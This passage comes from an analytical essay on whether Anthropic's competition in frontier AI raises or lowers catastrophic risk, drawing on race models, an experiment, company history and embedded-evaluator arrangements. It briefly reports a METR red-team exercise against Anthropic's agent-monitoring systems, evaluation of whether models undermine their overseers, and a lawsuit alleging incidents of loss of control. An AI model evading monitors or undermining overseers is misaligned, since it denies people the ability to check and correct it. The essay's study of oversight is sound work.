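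That calculation assumes that Anthropic's entry does not change any developer's risk. But a new competitor may speed up the race, which gives all the developers less time to make their systems safe. If each developer's risk rises by about 14 per cent in relative terms, to roughly 17 per cent for Anthropic and 34 per cent for the others, the total returns to 30 per cent and Anthropic's entry no longer reduces it. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the entrant's chance of being first and with how much safer its system is.

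| Entrant's chance of being first | Break-even rise if its system is half as risky as rivals' | Break-even rise if its system is four-fifths as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

A careful company that is unlikely to win can therefore do harm even if it speeds up the race only slightly. Working faster can improve its chance of winning, but also speeds up the race.

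How much time 14 per cent represents depends on how much each extra year of safety research reduces risk. If a year of research cuts everyone's risk by a tenth, the entrant cancels its benefit by bringing powerful AI forward by about 15 months. If a year cuts the risk by only 2 per cent, the entrant could bring powerful AI forward by more than six years before it did net harm. The faster people expect safety research to progress, the more they should worry about acceleration.

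The total risk also depends on whose place the entrant takes. Suppose a careful company with a 15 per cent risk already has a one-in-four chance of being first, and the newcomer takes over that chance. The total stays at 26.25 per cent, so any speeding-up of the race adds risk with no offsetting benefit. If Anthropic's founders would have made OpenAI more careful by staying, their departure raised OpenAI's risk as well, though they evidently doubted that they could have done so.

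Another participant in the debate objected that being first doesn't stop other companies from building the same thing afterwards. If a second system with a 30 per cent risk always follows the first, the chance that at least one of the two causes a catastrophe is 51 per cent without Anthropic and about 48 per cent with it. A relative rise of only about 5 per cent in that chance would cancel the benefit. The person who had proposed the figures accepted the objection, but replied that the first company could greatly influence how people first use the technology and what rules develop around it. If so, later systems would be less dangerous after a careful company's success than after a careless one's.

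Someone can accept that Anthropic's system would be safer and still reject premise 2. One forum commenter guessed that a superintelligence under Anthropic's control was a bit less likely to kill everyone than one under anybody else's, but thought Anthropic was probably making things worse overall by adding competition.

### The Armstrong model

In the worked example, each company's risk is fixed. In a real race, companies choose how much risk to take, taking their rivals into account. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known model of that choice.

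In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is larger, capability matters more in the race and a team gains relatively less by cutting precautions.

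A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

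The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

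With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 67 per cent with three teams and 80 per cent with five. Each extra team makes every other team less likely to win, so each has less to lose from lowering its safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

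| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely because it gives teams more to gain by beating a rival. Information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions to stay in front if the runner-up is close behind. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know only their own capabilities can be more dangerous than teams that know everyone's.

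Extra teams can even lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams in the race the winner is less likely to be weak. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. This case could support premise 2 only if skill counted for much more than the speed gained by cutting precautions, and if rivals knew little about each other's progress. Frontier companies know a lot about each other's progress because they release models every few months and hire one another's staff.

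The model is hard to apply to Anthropic, mainly because all the teams in it have the same payoffs and none values safety for its own sake. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse a race with one unusually careful team, but their assumptions are enough to work out the result. With two ordinary teams, μ and *e* equal to 1, and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a third team joins and always takes complete precautions, the ordinary teams lower their safety slightly, from 50 to about 48 per cent. The careful team wins only about 4 per cent of the time because its caution makes it slow, and the chance of disaster falls only to just under 50 per cent.

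If the newcomer settles for 75 per cent safety, it wins about 11 per cent of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to about 52 per cent. An ordinary third team would have raised it to 67 per cent. In this version of the race, adding a careful team is much safer than adding an ordinary one, but hardly safer than adding none.

The model also leaves out most of the ways Anthropic expects to help. In the model, a team cannot discover a safety method that others adopt, set an example that improves their precautions, or persuade a government to regulate them. The model also assumes that powerful AI arrives no earlier when more teams compete, so it leaves out the loss of research time. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests refinements such as giving each pair of teams its own level of enmity or letting the race unfold step by step.

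### Newer economic models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry spends more on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects powerful AI to leave it worse off. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. One more entrant could push the industry past that number.

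The model also supports premise 2 in one respect. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, if a company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. In the model, a government-backed project designed to put safety first could also improve the outcome in some circumstances. This result is the closest any of these models comes to showing that a careful newcomer helps. But a public project doesn't need customers or investors, while a company such as Anthropic has to sell competitive products to pay for its next model, so the company's promise to go slowly is harder to believe.

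Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race during what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. With three companies racing, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and says they are not estimates, so the comparisons matter more than the individual figures.

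Total risk rose with the number of companies in all the cases Gan calculated, even when each company put a smaller share of its computing power into research. If one company voluntarily adopted the slower pace, its rivals slowed only part of the way, and the industry got only part of the benefit of a common rule. If every company kept racing but spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 per cent. In Gan's model, a company that does more safety research but keeps up with the frontier therefore removes much less risk than one that could get every company to slow down.

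His result depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra months. When he assumes that most of the danger comes from having powerful systems around rather than from building stronger ones quickly, delay becomes less valuable because it prolongs exposure to that danger.

Fear of a shared catastrophe might also restrain the existing companies, even if no careful competitor joins them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and when the danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses.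 Replacing an ordinary company with a safety-focused one might therefore make a race safer, but the model doesn't cover the effect of adding a third firm.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that greater danger deters no one in races where the winner gets a large prize and everyone else gets little. A catastrophe would harm every company no matter which one caused it, so the harm counts equally on both sides of each company's decision and cancels out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, both firms earn profits as they advance, so each has a valuable business to protect by holding back. Companies' fear of a shared catastrophe may therefore matter less than how much a runner-up expects to keep.

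Having fewer companies would also have drawbacks. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought a concentrated industry might take better account of safety risks because it would face less pressure to deploy quickly, but they also expected higher prices and more concentrated economic power. Someone who worries about a single company controlling AI, as OpenAI's founders did, could accept some extra risk of an accident to keep that from happening.

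### An experiment with an AI race

In these models, behaviour follows from assumed motives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed people playing a race game for money. They recruited participants online and told each to act as one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people.

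In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

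The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely with a 90 per cent maximum than with 60 per cent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but they did not. The group with the 10 per cent maximum, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

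They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This pattern was weaker in the kind of analysis they had registered beforehand, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker, and the title overstates it. In one analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, at least after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). In a similar analysis that left out players' first moves, the result was not significant (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

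Copying could support premise 2 or undermine it. If companies behave like these players, a careful entrant could encourage caution as long as it stays careful, but would encourage others to cut corners if it started doing so itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But a player who always chose Safe would lose to one who always chose Unsafe, by 9 steps to 13.5 in a game of average length, so a careful company would need some other way to keep up.

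The experiment could not test whether an extra competitor makes people less safe, because every game had exactly two players. A setback in the game cost the winner a few pounds and harmed no one else, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to people outside the race. Members of the public playing for small sums may also behave differently from executives who manage billions of dollars and answer to a board.

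### The Claude that Anthropic held back

The clearest real-world test of premise 2 came in 2022, when Anthropic chose not to release its first version of Claude. If it had released Claude that summer, the public would probably have discovered capable chatbots some months earlier, and Anthropic might have had the success that OpenAI had with ChatGPT. Giving up such a large commercial opportunity is good evidence that Anthropic was more careful than an ordinary start-up.

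Anthropic did not prevent the race, however, and its existence may have helped to start it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4 when rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders told staff they needed to launch one within weeks. ChatGPT, which used an older model, came out on 30 November 2022. If this account is right, a careful competitor sped up OpenAI's launch without releasing anything itself. OpenAI was already close to releasing GPT-4, so the rumours probably brought its chatbot forward by months at most.

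Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March. The New York Times had reported in January that a Google presentation mentioned recalibrating the level of risk the company would accept when releasing the technology. Bloomberg reported in April that the head of Google's AI principles team had overruled colleagues who had judged Bard unready in a risk evaluation. She said the decision was not hers alone and senior managers had chosen to launch Bard as an experiment.

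This is direct evidence that one company's release made another more willing to take risks. Google had a strong reputation to protect, yet it changed its standards within weeks. The systems of 2023 could not cause a catastrophe, however, so this doesn't show how much less careful Google would be with a really dangerous one.

Anthropic released Claude to the public on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT had already set off the reaction at Google by then, so Claude's release added little to it. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 therefore avoided some acceleration and let the company join a commercial race that another company had started. Critics reply that a company founded to reduce the danger should have used its position to argue against that race instead of joining it.

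### Whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind

For Anthropic's first three years, its models generally trailed OpenAI's best. On 4 March 2024 the company released Claude 3 and published results in which the largest version, Opus, outscored GPT-4 on most of the standard tests listed. Several people who followed AI safety objected that Anthropic had said it would not push the frontier forward.

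Nobody produced a public promise from Anthropic not to advance the frontier. In 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them, which is weaker than committing to stay behind. The stronger claim came from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, recalled Amodei telling him that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others in the discussion said they had got the same impression from talking to staff.

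Defenders answered that Claude 3 was only slightly better than a model OpenAI had finished training in 2022, and that OpenAI probably had something stronger in development. If so, Anthropic had matched the frontier without advancing it. It was also publicly known that Anthropic wanted to lead eventually. In April 2023 TechCrunch had published details of a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In the same document, Anthropic suggested that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 could get too far ahead for others to catch up.

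The evidence suggests that Anthropic let some supporters believe it would observe a restriction that it never publicly adopted and that its own business plan contradicted. That matters for trust in its later promises, but Anthropic's move to the front also directly affects premise 2. A company that stays a little behind has little chance of being first but puts limited pressure on its rivals. Moving to the front improves its chance of being first but increases that pressure, because every release gives rivals something to beat. Supporters who had backed Anthropic expecting it to stay behind had reason to reassess whether it lowered the total risk once it led.

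### The founders' work at OpenAI

More broadly, critics charge that Anthropic's founders did more than almost anyone to speed up the field before they started the company. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The founders' work on scaling laws, which OpenAI published in January 2020, showed other laboratories that they could expect better models from more computing power. In 2017 Amodei and others published a method for training AI on human judgements of its output. They meant it as safety research, but it later helped turn language models into useful products.

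In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao writes that Amodei argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible without immediately releasing them, so that OpenAI would gain a lead and could use the time to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, while Amodei still worked there, and launched ChatGPT after he had left. People who build something for the sake of safety can thus lose influence over how others use it.

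According to Hao, GPT-3 excited researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta, and DeepMind put more resources into language models. Executives at Google and Meta were slower to commit money. She quotes a Chinese researcher who thought no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project before ChatGPT showed how the technology could be used. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

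That guess may be too high. Between August 2019 and February 2020, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had trained language models with about 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. GPT-3 was far larger, with 175 billion, but other companies were already scaling up their models. Amodei was also one of several people responsible for GPT-3. Sutskever and Radford were at least as committed to larger models, and OpenAI might have built GPT-3 without Anthropic's future founders, though perhaps later.

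Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on human judgements, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought it had sped up AI only modestly. He also argued that holding such methods back creates an "overhang", in which people underestimate what AI can do and then face more sudden progress when somebody applies the methods. On this view, speeding up AI while systems are still weak does less harm than speeding it up later, and may even help by giving society an early warning. This is a reasonable defence of work done in 2017 or 2020, but a much weaker argument for speeding up in 2026, when AI systems help with AI research and Anthropic's own chief executive wants the industry to slow down.

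Most of this history is about OpenAI, and the founders' work there was not a result of founding Anthropic. To judge Anthropic itself, we would need to know how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the company's own models and the competition they created, and nobody has a good estimate. The figures used earlier assume that Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being first and that each extra year of research reduces the risk by a tenth. On those figures, if Anthropic's system would be half as dangerous as its rivals', the company lowers the total risk as long as it speeds up the arrival of powerful AI by less than about 15 months. If its system would be four-fifths as dangerous, the limit is about six months.

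## Raising rivals' standards by example

Those estimates assume that Anthropic's existence does not make its rivals more careful. The company expects its practices to make them more careful through the race to the top, the first kind of influence in premise 3.

Even a small improvement in rivals' safety would matter, because one of them will probably build powerful AI first. If Anthropic's example made every rival's system 10 per cent less risky, the limit on how far Anthropic could speed up powerful AI would rise from about 15 months to about 25. With a reduction of only 2 per cent, the limit would be about 17 months.

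### How a practice is supposed to spread

By "race to the top", Amodei means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to get the rest of the industry to adopt it. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks candidates who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens without central direction.

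Amodei does not say what X is in his essay, but in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman he gave the example of interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. He said that people had joined Anthropic to do this work and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published large interpretability studies in 2024, using a method that Anthropic had helped popularise the year before. However, some of the interest at those companies predates Anthropic, since Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability work, did similar research at Google and OpenAI before he helped found the company.

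The hiring argument also assumes that candidates give their real reasons for choosing an employer. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will cite one of its practices just to show that they fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much that practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good, because rivals can end up adopting useful practices even when they overestimate how much recruits care about them.

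Cost is a bigger limitation. A rival that loses researchers because it lacks a safety practice will copy the practice only if those researchers are worth more than it costs. An interpretability team is cheap for a frontier company and may help improve its products. Holding back a flagship model for six months could cost billions of dollars and set the company behind the frontier, and a few extra recruits would hardly make up for that. Rivals can also win back some recruits by announcing a practice and carrying out only part of it, because candidates see the announcement but not the internal details. Cheap, visible practices should therefore spread more easily than expensive ones.

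Setting an example has one advantage over negotiating, which is that a company can copy a rival's published policy on its own initiative, without an agreement. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of this law may deter companies from cooperating on safety even where cooperation would be beneficial. An agreement to pause development, for example, could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output.

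### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025.

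The later frameworks have the same basic structure as Anthropic's, but their first versions differ in which dangers they include and what the developer would do if safeguards were not ready.

| Developer and date | Main dangers covered | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Misuse for catastrophic harm; models acting autonomously | Pause training or delay release |
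| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Put development or release on hold, or take additional precautions |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | No release at "high" risk and no further development at "critical" |

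OpenAI knew about Anthropic's version. In a document for the British government's AI summit in November 2023, it said it preferred the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy" to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because its models could become much more capable without becoming much larger. This is fairly good evidence of imitation, since a company that explains why it changed a name has usually looked at the original.

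Anthropic was the first company to adopt a policy of this kind, but governments and outside researchers were already promoting the idea. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for its summit, and listed "responsible capability scaling" first among the practices it wanted to see. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its policy and publicly urged other developers to write similar ones.

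Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI to publish its framework sooner and make it more like Anthropic's. It explains less about the companies that published only after the Seoul summit, because they had publicly promised governments that they would publish by a deadline. Several, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published in the last weeks before that deadline or shortly after. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, by showing governments that a company could accept such a policy, rather than through competition for staff and customers.

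Since then, frameworks have become partly a legal matter. Felstead notes that the European Union's AI Act raises the minimum standard for every developer of the most capable general-purpose models through its rules on evaluating models, reducing risks and reporting. Some American states now require frameworks too. Keeping a framework in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to match Anthropic.

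### What rivals left out or weakened

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it credited the earlier versions with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and giving state lawmakers an example to follow. Anthropic also acknowledged that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and that governments had acted very slowly.

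The lack of agreement matters because a framework restrains a company only when someone decides that a model has crossed a threshold. If the tests are ambiguous, a company can copy a rival's policy almost exactly and still reach the opposite conclusion about a similar model.

Mowshowitz also sets out the argument for the rewrite that Anthropic had committed first to holding back dangerous models so that others would follow, nobody did, and it was better to admit that the attempt had failed. This argument counts heavily against the race to the top. "Nobody" is too strong if it refers to written policies, because OpenAI and Meta both published conditions for stopping development. But no rival had taken a long, costly pause because its framework required one. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the company had misjudged what the policy and coordination environment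 would be by then.

An exception to the commitments also spread. The second version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic itself added little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy in April 2025. It may have copied Anthropic or worried about the same competitors. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked.

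Rivals have also been unreliable about reporting tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report on the model's safety tests weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without such a report, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticised the company. xAI published one in August. This offers some support for the race to the top, since the criticism may have helped bring the report out, but xAI had already released the model.

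Anthropic also loosened one of its early promises, an example that rivals could follow. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Claude Opus 4 needed the third level in May 2025, but the definition was incomplete, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic added that its current policy did describe the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. However, that policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised.

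### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to undergo independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

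Outside evaluators already had some access before the pledges. METR had run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In the spring of 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The September pledge was for broader access that would not require a separate project each time.

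The two companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, received narrower access and needed permission to publish.

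Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks but admitted that the parallel was imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank does not choose its examiner. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI both select the people who will assess them. Anthropic reduces this problem by requiring its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

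OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI. The details of Apollo's terms come partly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and those of Transluce's from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

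| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
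| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part, which is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, looked like contract work. METR received wider scope, since it could set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic's terms also fall short of full employee access, but by much less.

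The dispute became public in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee replied that the "part" was the entire training run of a frontier model.

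Both descriptions could be accurate. One complete training run may be a great deal of material, but Apollo had planned to examine training, evaluations and internal use. One of the four questions listed in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether models undermine their overseers when OpenAI's staff use them, and records of a single training run cannot answer it. However, Apollo kept the right to explain publicly how such limits affected its conclusions.

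### Telling imitation from other causes

Altman's pledge is the best evidence in either case that one company's example influenced another. It came within hours, in nearly the same terms, and before the White House accord existed. But a promise is easy to make, and OpenAI worked out the actual access over the next two months, by which time it had other reasons to let evaluators in.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Anyone who accepted that argument would want evaluators inside the companies whether or not Anthropic had invited them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general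 described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

An older example shows how a common cause can look like imitation. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models before and after release. The same agency had made arrangements with both companies, though someone who looked only at the companies might conclude that one had copied the other.

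Comparing companies that faced the same rules but different competition would give better evidence. If competition for hires leads companies to copy Anthropic, those that lose the most candidates to it should copy it first and most fully. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did write frameworks before Meta and xAI, but OpenAI and DeepMind also had more staff who already worried about catastrophic risk, so they might have acted first anyway. Records of why candidates turned down offers, and of how managers responded, would help to separate these explanations. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a lawsuit makes them public, as Musk's did with OpenAI's early emails.

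If a rival's policy contains an unusual definition or exception that no regulator asked for, copying is a likely explanation. If signatories of the White House accord that had made no earlier promise give evaluators as much access as OpenAI does, the accord was probably enough to produce that access. If OpenAI gives more, Altman's wish to match Anthropic may explain the difference.

How rivals respond when Anthropic weakens a practice also helps show whether they are copying Anthropic or following the law. If they were copying Anthropic, some of them should relax their own commitments after February 2026, when Anthropic relaxed its own. If they were following the law, they should keep whatever it requires and change the rest as it suits them. Burdensome practices would provide the best evidence. No law required Anthropic to put off pretraining its next model until January, so if a rival accepted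 a similar delay because of Anthropic's example, that would support the race to the top much more strongly than another published framework does.

### The cost of leading by example

A leading company can "pull others upward with more force", in Amodei's words, but it also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, with many mistakes, and that its record supports the overall strategy. But he accepts that a company can also raise standards without leading.

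Given that concession, the case for leading depends on how much extra influence the lead brings. Suppose, in the earlier example, that Anthropic's practices would make rivals' systems 5 per cent less risky if it stayed in second place and 10 per cent less risky if it led. Leading would then be worthwhile only if it brought powerful AI forward by less than about five months compared with staying second. That limit would rise if the calculation included the benefit of a greater chance of being first, and fall if it included the pressure on rivals to cut their precautions to catch up.

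Nobody has measured the extra influence, but the cases above suggest that it is not always large. Anthropic had its clearest success in 2023, when OpenAI announced its framework while Anthropic's models were behind OpenAI's. By September 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge at once but gave evaluators less access. The comparison is rough, since hosting embedded evaluators is harder for a company than adopting a written policy.

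Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and ran an internal research infrastructure team before leaving in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he argues that if employees believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety. He thinks the company began with a sincere purpose. In his account, it was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

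According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's standards may have little effect on other companies unless the companies trust and cooperate with each other. A rival that sees a safety practice as marketing, or as a way to shape regulation in Anthropic's favour, has less reason to copy it sincerely. Hostility between the companies would then weaken the influence that is supposed to justify competing.

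Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic's example draws rivals into two races. Rivals see that safety practices are possible and attract recruits, but they also see how quickly a company can approach superintelligence and how much money it can make on the way. They have a stronger incentive to copy the speed, because a better model brings in customers directly, while a better safety practice helps mainly through a company's reputation. Since Amodei accepts that a company can raise standards from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason to accept the extra speed in return for more influence.

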